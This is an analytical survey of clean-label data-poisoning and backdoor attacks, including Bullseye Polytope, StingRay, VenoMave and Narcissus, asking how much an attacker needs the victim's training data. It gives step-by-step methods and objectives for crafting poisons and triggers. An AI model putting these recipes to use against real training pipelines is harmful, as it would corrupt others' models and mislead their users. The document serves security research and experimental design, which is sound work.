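Both papers use the frog-to-ship task on CIFAR-10. The victim's fine-tuning set has 50 images from each class, and the attacker alters five of the ships. The 50 target frogs are in neither the pretraining set nor the fine-tuning set. The experiments use eight victim architectures, and the overlap tests cover only linear transfer learning.

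Zhu and colleagues trained 12 surrogates from four architectures and tested the poisons on the three groups of victims described earlier, which shared 50%, 50% and 0% of their pretraining images with the surrogates. Convex Polytope still worked in some cases with no overlap, even against architectures not among the surrogates. They report the success rates only in a bar chart without numbers, so the loss between settings is hard to state precisely.

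Aghakhani and colleagues pretrained the victims on images 1 to 2,400 and changed the surrogates' data instead. They used 18 surrogates from six architectures. The table compares these runs with their usual setting, in which the victims and surrogates have the same images. The leads are percentage-point differences averaged over the whole optimisation, not differences in final success.

| Victim's images, per class | Surrogates' images, per class | Overlap | Success rate reported in the text | Average lead over Convex Polytope |
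|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,800 | 1 to 4,800 | 100% | 47.25% for BP-3x | 7.44 for BP-3x, 8.38 for BP-5x |
| 1 to 2,400 | 1,201 to 3,600 | 50% | Shown only in a chart | 5.82 for the basic attack, 8.56 for BP-3x, 9.27 for BP-5x |
| 1 to 2,400 | 2,401 to 4,800 | 0% | 20–25% for both attacks | Hardly any |

With overlapping data, BP-3x succeeded in 189 of 400 attempts (47.25%). With no overlap, a success rate of 20–25% would be 80 to 100 successes, about half as many. An attacker who can accept failures could still use it. When the attacker could change pixels by only 0.01, which leaves the ships almost unaltered, the success rate was 4.5% even with the victim's pretraining data.

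The 400 attempts share 50 targets and 50 sets of poisons, so they are not independent. If the attack on each target either succeeded on all eight victims or failed on all eight, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about seven points. The drop of 22 to 27 points is probably too large to be chance. A lead of six to nine points is less certain, although using the same targets for both attacks removes some of the noise.

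Bullseye Polytope's lead was no smaller at 50% overlap than in the usual setting, but it almost disappeared at 0%. This may be because centring the target protects only against moderate shifts in the features. If the victim's features differ so much that the target lands far outside the polytope, its position inside the surrogates' polytopes no longer matters. The paper does not test this explanation by measuring the gap r in the victims.

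### Less overlap or less data?

The fall from 47.25% to 20–25% cannot be attributed to overlap alone, because the amount of data changed too. Victims and surrogates had 4,800 images per class in the usual setting, but 2,400 in the runs with reduced overlap. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, too few for two disjoint sets of 4,800. A run in which victims and surrogates both had the first 2,400 images per class would have separated the two effects, but neither paper reports one.

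Simple averages show why this matters. Suppose the victim and the attacker each average n examples with variance σ², and share a fraction q of them. The shared examples cancel when we subtract one average from the other, which leaves (1 − q)n examples on each side, so the difference has variance

2(1 − q)σ²/n.

This is σ²/2,400 when each side has 4,800 examples and none overlap, and also when each side has 2,400 and half overlap. In this simple case, doubling both datasets helps the attacker as much as sharing half of the examples. Neural networks are not averages, but the formula suggests that an attack using a disjoint substitute would lose less if both sides had more data.

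The two reduced-overlap runs by Aghakhani and colleagues can be compared fairly because the victims had the same images in both and the surrogates had the same number of images. Data size therefore can't explain why Bullseye Polytope lost its lead when overlap fell from 50% to 0%. The researchers also call the 20–25% success rates at zero overlap "much lower", apparently compared with those at 50%. If so, overlap itself matters, though the text gives no figure for how much.

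*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) uses a better design, although it studies evasion. The surrogate and the victim train on different halves of the available data at 0% overlap and on the same half at 100%, so every model has the same amount of data. This design varies overlap by sharing whole classes, so a poisoning version would have to share individual images instead.

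Two networks trained on the same data can still represent an image differently, because training also involves random choices. Aghakhani and colleagues report results from a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which the attacker has a single ResNet-18 network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When the victim used the same network, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time. When the victim used a ResNet-18 with different parameters, the rate fell to 10%, and Convex Polytope's fell from 33% to 7%. An attacker with only one surrogate can thus lose most of the attack's success without any difference in data. The overlap experiments reduce this problem by using 18 surrogates, so an attacker with one may not keep half of the successes as they did.

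### What "no overlap" leaves out

The percentages refer to the pretraining set, not the fine-tuning set D. The experiments therefore measure how much it helps an attacker to know the data the victim's features were learned from, and they provide little evidence about the value of knowing D.

Even at 0% overlap, the attacker has some contact with D. The attacker makes the poisons from ships in the victim's fine-tuning set, and all five reach the victim, where they make up a tenth of the ship class. Someone who posts altered pictures on the web could create the same situation, since the pictures become part of D when the victim collects them. But this attacker can't be sure that all five will arrive or make up such a large share of their class. With three poisons instead of five, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 42.5% to 28% in a shorter run with full pretraining overlap.

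The unseen images in D also affect whether the attack succeeds. Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks failed mainly because the fine-tuning set contained a real frog whose features were close to the target's. The classifier then had a correct example next to the target, and it sometimes labelled the poisons "frog" as well. Success stayed at about 40% as the limit on pixel changes rose from 0.05 to 0.3. Using more poisons raised it to 49.5% with seven and 57.75% with ten, probably because they outnumbered the nearby frogs. An attacker who could read D might instead target a frog with no close neighbours, but neither paper measures how much this would help.

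All the images also come from CIFAR-10, so even the disjoint surrogates were trained on data from the victim's distribution. Aghakhani and colleagues also used targets from another source, a collection of photographs of rotating cars, and assumed that the victim fine-tunes on that collection. With end-to-end transfer learning and one target image, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 51% of the time and Convex Polytope 34%. But the surrogates were again trained on the victim's full pretraining set, so this result does not show how well the attacks work when the attacker's own data come from a different source.

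### Are high-capacity victims easier to attack?

Zhu and colleagues found that, with no overlap, their poisons worked better on the networks they describe as high-capacity, DPN92 and DenseNet121, than on those they describe as low-capacity, SENet18 and MobileNetV2. They suggest that high-capacity models probably overfit more to their training set. The surrogates included one network from each pair, DPN92 and SENet18, so sharing an architecture with the victim does not explain the difference.

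Their explanation is ambiguous because the victim has two training sets. If they mean the fine-tuning set, the explanation agrees with the theory, because the convex hull argument requires the classifier to label the poisons "ship", and a classifier that overfits will do so. In the experiments of Aghakhani and colleagues, the victims gave the poisons that label only 84% of the time. But in linear transfer learning, the victim fits only the last layer to the fine-tuning set. That layer's ability to overfit depends on the number and quality of the features, and only indirectly on the size of the network beneath it.

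If they mean the pretraining set, we might expect the opposite result. A network that overfits its pretraining images should have features specific to those images, and surrogates trained on other images would predict those features less well.

Another possible explanation is that networks that generalise well may represent new pictures in similar ways even when they learned from different examples, which would make the gap r smaller. Zhu and colleagues similarly write that the attack may stay powerful without the training data if the victim generalises well. Similar complexity could also help, since Cinà and colleagues cite evidence that poisons transfer better when the surrogate's complexity matches the victim's. Zhu and colleagues single out only one of the four surrogate architectures, SENet18, as low-capacity, so most of the surrogates may have resembled the high-capacity victims.

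Choosing between these explanations would require measuring how often each victim labels the poisons "ship" and how far the target lies from the poisons' convex hull. The published results do not break these measurements down by overlap.

The pattern also changes when the victim retrains the whole network. Zhu and colleagues first attacked such victims using only last-layer features, with surrogates that had the full pretraining data. Almost every attack failed. ResNet18 was the most vulnerable, even though it was not a surrogate architecture, and no attack succeeded against ResNet50, even though it was one. They argue that good generalisation helps the victim in this setting, because a network that can adjust all its layers learns to tell the target from the poisons. Attacking several layers at once raised success above 60% on the four architectures also used as surrogates. Neither paper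 tests this stronger attack with less overlap, so the 20–25% figure should not be applied to victims who retrain every layer.

### Models trained from scratch

When the victim trains a network from random starting values, the network learns its features from the same data that contain the poisons. Overlap then refers to D itself, so an experiment with these victims would measure more directly how much the attack loses when the data overlap less.

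Feature collision is of little use here because there is no stable feature extractor to attack. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) reports a 0% success rate for it and introduces a different method. The attacker simulates two steps of the victim's training on clean data and poisons, checks how the target's classification changes, and adjusts the poisons accordingly. The attacker repeats this across 24 surrogate models at different stages of training. With poisons making up 1% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes. It also succeeded more than 15% of the time on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training settings, with poisons making up 0.5% of the data. However, the researchers uploaded the whole dataset themselves and had made the poisons using that same dataset, so the attacker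 knew all of D.

Huang and colleagues did test one kind of uncertainty about D, in which the victim collects only some of the attacker's poisons. They made 5,000 poisons together and gave the victim only 500. Those 500 worked better than 500 made as a complete set. Losing poisons at random therefore doesn't necessarily ruin an attack that uses hundreds of them, although the victims in this test still had the clean images that the attacker had used.

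Gradient matching depends less directly on the clean data. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that training changes the parameters θ step by step, each time in the direction that best fits the examples. The attacker would like to add the target to D with the wrong label, but a human checker would notice. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled images so that fitting them moves θ in nearly the same direction. If a is the gradient of the attacker's loss on the target and u is the total gradient of the training loss on the poisons, the attacker minimises

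1 − (a·u)/(‖a‖‖u‖),

which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Geiping and colleagues note that this calculation needs only the poisons, the target and one trained set of parameters, so the attacker does not need precise knowledge of the full training set. A surrogate trained on D' could supply the parameters. But the claim concerns what the calculation requires, and it does not tell us how well the poisons would work if D' shared few or no examples with D.

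*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extends gradient matching to backdoors and uses more of the training data. The attacker trains a surrogate on the full training set, picks the images with the largest gradients to alter, and estimates the backdoor's gradient from other training images. The attacker also retrains the surrogate several times on the poisoned set. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, triggered images fooled a ResNet-18 victim 85% of the time. Souri and colleagues call some of their tests black-box because the attacker does not know the victim's architecture or training procedure, but the attacker still has the victim's training data. The selection and retraining steps both use that data, and together they more than tripled the success rate.

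No known experiment varies data overlap for either gradient-matching attack. Later work on defences has had little reason to run one, since a defender usually wants to test against a strong attacker. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), for example, includes gradient matching among its attacks and explicitly gives the attacker full knowledge of the training data.

It is hard to predict from the polytope experiments how much gradient matching would lose with less overlap. Gradient-matching poisons already have to work on victims with different random starting values, so different clean data might weaken them only a little. But the gradients have to stay aligned throughout the victim's training, and different clean data could make the surrogate and victim differ more at every step. CIFAR-10 is large enough for a controlled test that splits it into two halves of 25,000 images. The victim would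 train on one half, and the surrogates on the same half, a mixture of both, or the other half, with the same targets and number of poisons each time.

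## Can an attack work as well with less of the victim's data?

In the polytope experiments, success roughly halved when the attacker's pretraining images no longer overlapped with the victim's. There was no such simple decline in two other studies, one of the StingRay attack on an image classifier and a malware detector, and one of the VenoMave attack on a speech recogniser. These studies are better evidence of the value of knowing D, because they vary the attacker's share of the data that the victim trains on. In some comparisons, the attacker with less of the victim's data did at least as well, but most of the differences are small, and the number of clean examples or poisons often changed along with the overlap.

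### How StingRay makes its poisons

Suciu and colleagues designed StingRay as a clean-label targeted attack for many kinds of model. Suppose someone has written a malicious Android app and wants a malware detector to call it benign. The attacker trains a surrogate on D' and then makes the poisons one at a time:

1. Search D' in random order for an example that has the wanted label ("benign") and is close to the target. This is the base example.
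2. Copy a few of the target's features into the base example to make a poison.
3. Retrain the surrogate with the poison added.
4. Stop if the surrogate misclassifies the target or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 1.

If the surrogate still classifies the target correctly at the end, or has become much less accurate on other inputs, the attacker calls off the attack. Different poisons copy different features of the target, and no single poison looks much like it. Together, the poisons teach the model to associate many of the target's features with the wrong label.

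The malware detector was Drebin, a linear support vector machine that represents each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for permission to edit contacts. Each poison was a benign app with ten of the target's features added. The attacker could use up to 425 poisons, or 0.5% of the victim's training set. Suciu and colleagues also built real apps this way and submitted them to VirusTotal. When VirusTotal still labelled the base app benign, it also labelled 89% of the poisons benign. The victim would have received the other 11% labelled as malware.

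For images, the attacker changes the base example's pixels until its features are closer to the target's. Suciu and colleagues compared features at the network's third hidden layer. Features from early layers carry over better to other networks, but matching them takes larger changes to the image.

### Perceived, actual and potential success

A StingRay attacker launches only the attacks that work on the surrogate. Suciu and colleagues therefore report two success rates on the victim in addition to perceived success. Actual success is the share of all attempted attacks that the attacker launches and that work on the victim. Potential success is the share that would work on the victim if the attacker launched them all.

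In one Drebin experiment, perceived, actual and potential success were 36%, 29% and 39%. Of every 100 attempts, seven worked on the surrogate but failed on the victim, and ten would have worked on the victim but looked like failures to the attacker. A poor surrogate can therefore lower actual success both by producing poisons that fail and by leading the attacker to give up on poisons that would succeed.

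### Images: little loss, but a favourable test

For CIFAR-10, the researchers attacked 100 target images, so the percentages below are also numbers of attacks.

| Attacker's images | How many the victim also has | Perceived success | Actual success | Potential success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| 35,000 | 35,000 | 73% | 68% | 76% |
| 45,000 | About 40,000 | 82% | 69% | 74% |
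| 50,000 | About 40,000 | 70% | 62% | 68% |

Suciu and colleagues label the last two settings "unknown training set", but describe an attacker who has 80% of the victim's images and some others from the same distribution. The figure of 40,000 follows from that description. Coverage is therefore at least 70% in every row, so the table does not show how well an attacker would do with few or none of the victim's images.

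The first row shows how noisy the results are. The attacker had all of the victim's data and used the same kind of network, so the three rates should have been equal. Instead, eight attacks worked only on the surrogate and four worked only on the victim. Suciu and colleagues traced this to randomness in the order in which the software processed the examples. If 12 attacks in 100 can change their outcome with the same data, the differences between 70%, 69% and 68% mean nothing. The drop from 69% to 62% could also be chance, since its standard error is about seven points if we treat the runs as independent.

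Suciu and colleagues also point out that potential success was higher with 35,000 images than with all 50,000, and suggest that more knowledge may not always help. That may be true, but a difference of two attacks is weak evidence for it.

The set-up also made the clean data less important. The victim first trained a network on clean images and then updated it with batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poisons. The researchers used whichever mixture worked best. The poisons therefore had a large influence on each update, however many clean images the victim had. An attacker who posts pictures for a scraper to find can't control how many poisons go into each batch.

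An evasion attack in the same study lost far more of its effectiveness. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, but only 18% of the time when the attacker had 35,000 of the victim's 50,000 images. With 80% of the victim's images and some other images, it succeeded only 18% or 19% of the time. This is probably because an attacker with full knowledge can work on the victim's exact network, while training without some of the data produces a different one. A lower success rate with partial knowledge can therefore reflect the loss of the exact model more than the loss of particular examples.

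### Malware: separating size from overlap

The Drebin experiments used 1,717 target apps and a victim trained from scratch on clean apps and poisons together. Some substitutes were much smaller, and two shared no apps with the victim. The last column gives the average number of poisons in successful attacks.

| Attacker's apps | Relation to the victim's set | Perceived success | Actual success | Potential success | Poisons |
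|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85,148 | The whole set | 50% | 50% | 50% | 77 |
| 8,514 | Part of the set | 69% | 27% | 27% | 57 |
| 8,514 | Disjoint | 53% | 21% | 24% | 62 |
| 43,865 | Disjoint | 36% | 29% | 39% | 100 |

When the attacker had only a tenth of the victim's apps, the attack's actual success rate fell from 50% to 27%, while its perceived success rate, measured on the attacker's surrogate model, rose from 50% to 69%. A surrogate trained on fewer apps is less accurate and also easier to poison. For example, 57 poisons are about 0.7% of the training data for a surrogate with 8,514 apps, but less than 0.1% of the victim's. Since StingRay stops adding poisons as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the target, an attacker with little data stops too early. The side effects were also larger on the surrogate, whose performance on other apps fell by 10%, compared with 1% for the victim's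 model. This could lead a careful attacker to abandon attacks that would have gone unnoticed.

When the attacker could alter only the features in an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, perceived success again rose and actual success fell as the attacker had less data. With 85,148 apps, both were 32%. With 8,514 apps, perceived success was 49% and actual success was 16%, and with 851 apps they were 73% and 12%.

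The two substitutes of 8,514 apps allow a fairer test of overlap with D. Both attackers had the same amount of data and faced the same victim, but only the first had members of D. Actual success was 27% for the first attacker and 21% for the second. Potential success differed by only three points, so about half of the gap came from attacks the second attacker wrongly called off. With 1,717 attacks, a six-point gap is about four standard errors. But attacks that share one surrogate dataset are not independent, and Suciu and colleagues report only one result for each size and type of sample.

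The amount of data appears to matter more than its overlap with the victim's data. When the disjoint substitute dataset grew from 8,514 to 43,865 apps, actual success rose from 21% to 29% and potential success from 24% to 39%. An attacker with this larger sample did slightly better than one with a tenth of the victim's own apps.

However, the disjoint attackers may have had a handicap unrelated to D. The victim's 85,148 apps and the 43,865 others add up to 129,013. Suciu and colleagues describe Drebin as having 123,453 apps, including 5,560 malicious ones, and these two figures have the same sum. The larger disjoint sample was therefore probably every app outside the victim's training set, which is also where the targets came from. Unless the researchers removed the targets, the surrogate was trained on them with their correct labels, so it would have been harder to fool than the victim.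 This could explain why the attack needed more poisons and why potential success was higher than perceived success.

If the smaller disjoint sample was a random part of the larger one, it contained about a fifth of the targets. If every attack on those targets failed and the others succeeded 27% of the time, as they did with the victim's own apps, overall success would be about 22%, close to the 21% that the researchers measured. The drop of about six points in the equal-sized comparison may therefore overstate the effect of losing all overlap with the victim's data.

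On Drebin, other gaps in the attacker's knowledge made a larger difference. Actual success was 3% when the attacker knew only 20% of the features and 12% when the attacker knew 60%. It was 33% to 35% when the attacker used a different learning algorithm or the wrong settings for the same one. On images, missing features or a smaller network made little difference, and actual success stayed between 63% and 71%.

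### Do the poisons need particular clean examples?

Suciu and colleagues suggest that the image attacker with 50,000 images did worse than the one with 45,000 because StingRay's poisons depend on certain clean examples in the victim's training set. StingRay takes its base examples from D', so as the attacker adds images that the victim does not have, a larger share of the poisons come from base examples missing from D. That share would be about one in nine with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and one in five with 50,000. A poison has more support when its base example is in D, because the victim has already learned to give the wanted label to something near the target and the poison only has to extend the region with that label.

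Nobody tested this explanation by removing the base examples from the victim's set and leaving everything else unchanged. The two image results that prompted it are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Drebin provides a stronger contrast. The attacker with 8,514 of the victim's apps had all of its base examples in D, while the attacker with the disjoint sample had none there. The disjoint attacker still succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 27% for the other, so base examples in D may help, but the attack can work without them.

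Having the base apps in the victim's training data could also weaken the attack on Drebin. A support vector machine is not affected by training examples that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. If the victim's model is trained on the base app and confidently classifies it as benign, it may do the same for the poison, which would then have no influence on the model.

Which clean examples lie near the target may matter more. Clean neighbours with the target's true label compete with the poisons, as the real frogs did in the Bullseye Polytope experiments, whereas clean neighbours with the label the attacker wants may help them. An attacker who can read D can count both kinds of neighbour, but one who can't can still estimate how common they are from a disjoint sample of the same distribution.

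### VenoMave and the two halves of a speech dataset

*VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) attacked a system that recognises spoken digits. The system cuts a recording into short overlapping frames, and a neural network estimates which of 95 states (parts of words) each frame belongs to. A second model then finds the most likely sequence of digits. To make the system recognise one recording of "eight" as "nine", the attacker has to make the network assign the recording's frames to the states of "nine" instead of those of "eight".

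VenoMave treats this as a separate targeted attack on each frame. The attacker takes other recordings' frames that correctly belong to the wanted state and alters them until their average features are close to the target frame's, as in Bullseye Polytope. Because the victim trains from scratch, the attacker retrains eight surrogates on the poisoned data, adjusts the poisons and repeats.

The number of poisons depends on how much competition the attacker expects. If the target frame belongs to state Y, the attacker uses

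number of poison frames = r × (number of training frames in state Y),

rounded up, with r usually set to 0.005. Common states get more poisons because the victim has more clean frames that could keep the target in its correct state. With the full training set, this meant altering about 25 seconds out of 15,254, or 0.17% of the audio. Those seconds were spread over an average of 388 recordings, however, which is 4.5% of the 8,623 in the training set. Listeners transcribed 87% of the poisoned recordings they heard with their original labels, so not all of the poisons were clean-label.

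The recordings come from TIDIGITS, whose training set has 112 speakers. Aghakhani and colleagues split these speakers in half and gave the attacker only the first half. They tested the same poisons on a victim trained on the second half and on a victim trained on both halves. The table also includes their result for an attacker who had both halves. In all three settings, they ran 30 attacks, and the attacker didn't know the victim's network or training settings.

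| Attacker's speakers | Victim's speakers | Coverage | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | Both halves | 100% | 26 | 86.67% |
| First half | Both halves | 50% | 24 | 80.00% |
| First half | Second half | 0% | 26 | 86.67% |

An attacker with none of the victim's clean recordings did as well as one with all of them. The attacker also had no recordings of the victim's speakers, which makes this a stricter test than splitting the recordings at random. The victim's data lacked the original versions of the poisoned recordings, so VenoMave does not seem to need them there, whereas StingRay does, according to its designers. When the researchers simulated playing the target recording aloud in different rooms, these poisons still succeeded 33% to 73% of the time. However, the attacker's and victim's recordings came from one dataset, with the same 11 words and quiet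 recording conditions.

### Dilution in the speech experiment

The attack succeeded less often with 50% coverage than with none, but coverage wasn't the only difference. The victim trained on both halves had about twice as much clean data and received the same poisons, so the poisons made up about half as large a share of its training set. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that this smaller share lowered the success rate.

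If the attacker applies VenoMave's formula to frames in only the first half of the data, r = 0.005 gives about half as many poisons as it would for the full set. For a victim who trains on both halves, the effective value of r is therefore about 0.0025. In tests where the attacker had all of the victim's data, success was 23.33% at r = 0.001, 76.67% at 0.003 and 86.67% at 0.005. Since 0.0025 lies between the first two values, dilution alone could have reduced success by at least as much as the observed drop. The overlap may even have helped the attacker, but this experiment does not show by how much.

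The difference between 86.67% and 80.00% may also be due to chance. It amounts to two attacks out of 30, and the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 70–95% and 63–90%. Even if only two attacks changed their outcome, both would change in the same direction half of the time by chance. The equal results at 0% and 100% coverage are just as uncertain. With so few attacks, a moderate benefit from knowing D could easily go unnoticed.

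### What a controlled experiment would hold fixed

The speech experiment would be much more informative with one extra run that tested the existing poisons on a victim trained only on the first half of the speakers. That victim would receive the same poisons and have about as much clean data as the one trained on the second half, but all of its clean data would overlap with the attacker's. A victim trained on half of the speakers from each group would add a setting with 50% overlap.

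These victims would still differ in ways unrelated to overlap, since one half of the speakers might produce a more vulnerable model. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with the halves exchanged. They should also keep the network architectures and training settings the same throughout, because Demontis and colleagues found that the surrogate's complexity affects transfer.

An experiment can also keep the victim's set fixed and change the attacker's. Suppose the victim's set D has n examples and a reserve from the same distribution has another n. For a coverage of q, the attacker gets qn examples from D and (1 − q)n from the reserve, so the attacker's set D' always has n examples. This avoids the drop in surrogate quality that affected the Drebin attackers with 8,514 apps.

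Every attacker should make the same fixed number of poisons. StingRay's stopping rule does not ensure this, because an attacker whose surrogate is easy to fool uses fewer poisons. Every attacker should also launch every attack, so that the results measure potential success. Researchers could separately measure how often the attacker would have misjudged an attack.

The base examples should be the same at every level of overlap, and they could come from a small separate pool outside both D and the reserve. Researchers could then run the whole experiment twice, once with the original base examples added to the victim's clean data and once with the same number of other clean examples added instead. This would test the explanation that Suciu and colleagues give for StingRay. The targets should also be the same in every run, and no surrogate or victim should train on them.

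The experiment would need about 490 independent attacks per setting, rather than 30, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 86.67% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same targets in every setting would probably reduce that number. But attacks that share a data split are not independent, so the researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with several random splits.

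## What can a backdoor attacker do with one class or a small part of the data?

A targeted attacker has to predict how the victim's model will represent one particular input. A backdoor attacker avoids much of this problem by choosing the trigger. They put the same pattern on the poisons and later on any input they want the model to misclassify, so the poisons only have to teach the model to associate that pattern with a class.

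An attacker who can also choose the labels has little need for the rest of the victim's clean training data. A clean-label attacker can only put the trigger on images that really belong to the target class, and then missing data can hinder the attack.

### Why clean labels make a backdoor harder to teach

A simple logistic classifier illustrates the difficulty. Suppose it answers "bird" when b + τ is positive, where b is the contribution of an image's ordinary features and τ is the contribution of the trigger. Training on clean images has already given birds b = 4 and all other images b = −4. The attacker needs τ to exceed 4, so that the trigger turns a typical truck into a "bird". For an example labelled "bird", the training loss is log(1 + e^(−b−τ)), and each training step raises τ by an amount proportional to

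1/(1 + e^(b+τ)).

When τ is still 0, this is 0.98 for a truck that carries the trigger and the false label "bird", but only 0.018 for a real bird that carries the trigger. The mislabelled truck has about 55 times the effect. The model already classifies the real bird correctly from its ordinary features, so training on that image does little to teach it the trigger.

In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested three older methods that put a trigger only on the birds in CIFAR-10. The methods exceeded 90% success once 70% of the bird images were poisoned. By then, the model's accuracy on clean birds had dropped from 94% to about 85%, while accuracy on every other class was at least 89%, so a victim who compared accuracy by class would notice.

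One of these methods, the Label-Consistent attack, lowers b in the example by making the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. It adds adversarial noise or blends in features of other classes, and both require images from those classes. The Hidden Trigger attack and Sleeper Agent alter target-class images so that their features or gradients resemble those of triggered images from another class. These attacks also rely on a model trained on every class.

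### Narcissus: one class and some public images

All of these attacks start with an arbitrary trigger, such as a coloured patch, and use the poisons to train the model to associate it with the target class. Zeng and colleagues instead design a trigger that strongly pushes a model's prediction towards the target class even before any poisoning. Their attacker might be someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a face-recognition dataset. This person knows the task and has examples of one class, but does not know who else is in the dataset. They can also collect other people's faces from the web. Zeng and colleagues assume that these public images share no classes with D and may differ from it in lighting and background.

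The attack has five steps:

1. Train a surrogate on the public images, so that it learns features that are useful for this kind of task.
2. Fine-tune the surrogate for five epochs (passes through the data) on the target-class examples.
3. Find one pattern, δ, that makes the surrogate as confident as possible about the target class when added to all of those examples.
4. Add δ to a few target-class images and submit them with their correct labels.
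5. Once the victim has deployed the model, multiply δ by three and add it to any image that the model should misclassify.

In the third step, the attacker solves

minimise over δ: Σ L(f(x + δ), t),

where the sum runs over the target-class examples x, f is the surrogate, t is the target class and L is the classification loss. No pixel value may change by more than 16 of its 255 levels.

The trigger is meant to change the label of trucks, but the attacker optimises it on birds, which the surrogate should already classify as birds. Zeng and colleagues argue that a pattern that makes every bird more bird-like points towards the inside of the class. That direction depends mainly on the birds, whereas a pattern that pushes trucks just across the boundary depends on where the boundary lies, and the attacker has no trucks to locate it with. The victim's clean birds may also help the attack, since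 they train the model to respond to the kind of features that δ contains. In the logistic example, τ would then start above zero, and the poisons would only have to raise it further.

The fine-tuning in the second step has to be short. If the surrogate gives the target class probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. A surrogate trained for too long on only birds becomes so confident that the gradient gives the optimiser almost no information about how to improve the trigger.

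The table gives the success rates on three image collections. PubFig contains photographs of 83 public figures, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives the best result among the Label-Consistent, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent attacks, which had data from every class and used the same number of poisons.

| Victim's data | Attacker's public images | Poisons | Share of training set | Share of target class | Narcissus | Best of the three |
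|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| PubFig | CelebA (faces) | 3 | 0.024% | About 2% | 99.9% | 0.15% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Caltech-256 (objects) | 50 | 0.05% | About 10% | 85.8% | 4.0% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.4 percentage points of a clean model's in all three cases. According to the abstract of the published version, *Narcissus* (2023), the poisons make up less than 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set. In the 2022 experiments, the 0.5% figure roughly fits only CIFAR-10. With 200 classes, 0.05% of the training set is about a tenth of one class, so an attacker who contributes a small class may have to alter a noticeable part of it.

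Zeng and colleagues also made a small square version of the trigger for use on physical objects. They altered 50 bullfrog pictures in Tiny-ImageNet, trained a model on the poisoned data, and then held a phone displaying the trigger in front of a camera. The model's prediction changed to "bullfrog", but the evidence is a video demonstration without a measured success rate.

### What the comparison can and cannot tell us

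Narcissus did far better than attacks that used the whole training set, which shows the benefit of a better trigger when poisons are scarce. It does not show that the rest of the data has no value, because the other attacks had arbitrary triggers and far fewer poisons than their designers usually use. Sleeper Agent, for example, succeeded 85% of the time in its designers' tests, where it altered 1% of CIFAR-10, or 20 times as many images as in this comparison.

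To measure how much the missing classes matter, we would have to run the same attack with a surrogate trained on all of D. Zeng and colleagues call this surrogate an "oracle model" but use it only to explain the method and report no results for it. On CIFAR-10, it could raise the attack's success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points, because the attack already succeeds 97.4% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, it could raise the rate by up to 14 points.

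It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the poisons. A pattern that looks like strong evidence for a class might fool even an unpoisoned model, in which case the attack is partly evasion. Zeng and colleagues report success rates of 0.44%, 0% and 0.13% for clean models on the three datasets, but do not say which trigger, if any, was on the test images. The 0.44% may come from images without a trigger, since a clean CIFAR-10 model with a 4.4% error rate would mistake about 0.5% of ordinary images for birds if it spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes.

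The 2022 version has no experiment that varies the number of target-class examples or the choice of public images. The closest experiment, on CIFAR-10, varies how long the attacker fine-tunes the surrogate on the target class and how many steps the attacker uses for the trigger. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Fine-tuning on the target class | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
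|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 75.3 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| 1 epoch | 90.6 | 91.5 | 95.4 | 90.6 |
| 5 epochs | 77.2 | 90.1 | 96.0 | 97.4 |
| 10 epochs | 79.4 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 85.7 |
| 15 epochs | 90.5 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 83.8 |

With a surrogate that had never seen the victim's data, the attack still succeeded up to 85.9% of the time. Even in that row, however, the attacker optimised the trigger on real bird images, so we can't infer how well the attack would work with only a handful of them or with images from another source. The headline figure of 97.4% is the best of the 20 settings. An attacker could not find the best setting by testing on the victim's model, and so should expect a rate closer to the table's typical 85% to 90%.

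The public images may have been more useful than the assumption of separate classes suggests. Tiny-ImageNet has a class for bullfrogs and CIFAR-10 has one for frogs. Unless the researchers removed such classes, the surrogate had learned to recognise at least one kind of object in the victim's data, though under a different label. An attacker who can find only distantly related public images might do worse.

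Knowing the victim's architecture made little difference. Zeng and colleagues tested Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with nine combinations of surrogate and victim architecture, and success ranged from 82% to 100%. GoogLeNet was the best surrogate against every victim, including those with a different architecture, and was also the most accurate of the three networks on ordinary images. Bullseye Polytope with a single surrogate lost most of its success even when the victim's network differed only in its parameters. A Narcissus trigger only has to resemble a class that any good classifier must learn to recognise.

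### Three kinds of partial data

An attacker may also have a small sample of every class, or images that show the right objects but come from the wrong source. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, consider a victim who combines data from several contributors, one of whom is malicious. They distinguish three limits on what this contributor has:

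- A number-constrained attacker has examples from the same distribution as the rest of D, but fewer of them.
- A class-constrained attacker has examples of only some classes. The Narcissus attacker is an extreme case, with only the target class.
- A domain-constrained attacker has examples of the right classes from a different source, such as cars from ImageNet when the other contributors supply cars from CIFAR-10.

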